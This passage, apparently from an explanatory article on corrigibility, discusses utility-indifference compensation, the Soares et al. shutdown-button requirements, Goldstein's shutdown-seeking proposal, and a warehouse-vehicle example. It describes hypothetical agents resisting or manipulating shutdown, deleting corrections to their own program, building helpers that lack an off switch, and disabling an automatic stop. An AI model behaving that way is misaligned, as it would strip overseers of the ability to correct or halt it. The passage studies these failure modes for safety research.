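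The compensation is equally fragile. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent could delete the correction from its own program without gaining or losing any expected reward. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new reward, which would give the agent a small incentive to keep the correction. If the correction subtracts only 99% of the 15 points in the example, the agent gains 0.15 points. But if the agent can influence whether the switch happens, this gain also gives it a slight incentive to cause the switch.

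Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, place indifference within a broader aim. They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators intervene to correct it, despite the usual incentives to resist. They looked for a utility function for an agent with a shutdown button that would meet four requirements:

- The agent shuts down safely when somebody presses the button.
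- It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
- It has no incentive to cause anyone to press it.
- Any new subsystems it builds, and any later versions of itself, also shut down on command.

Compensation addresses the second and third requirements. The loose antenna example shows why it does not ensure the first. An agent also loses nothing by building a helper without a button, which violates the fourth. Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal had yet met all their requirements and that the problem remained wide open.

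Making shutdown valuable to the agent would give it a reason to maintain the button. But such an agent may manipulate people into pressing it, a danger Soares and colleagues also raised. In *Shutdown seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) considers this problem less serious than it seems, arguing that an agent with access to its own off button would simply press it. That might be tolerable for an agent that would otherwise escape human control, but a warehouse vehicle that switched itself off at the first opportunity would be useless.

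Engineers can also avoid relying on the agent to maintain the switch. They can inspect the antenna themselves, stop the vehicle automatically whenever the signal is lost, and impose a constraint against damaging the equipment. The automatic stop works whatever the cause of the lost signal, but it also shuts the vehicle down at every radio fault. If the vehicle is indifferent to the change of reward but not to being stopped, it has a reason to disable the automatic stop.
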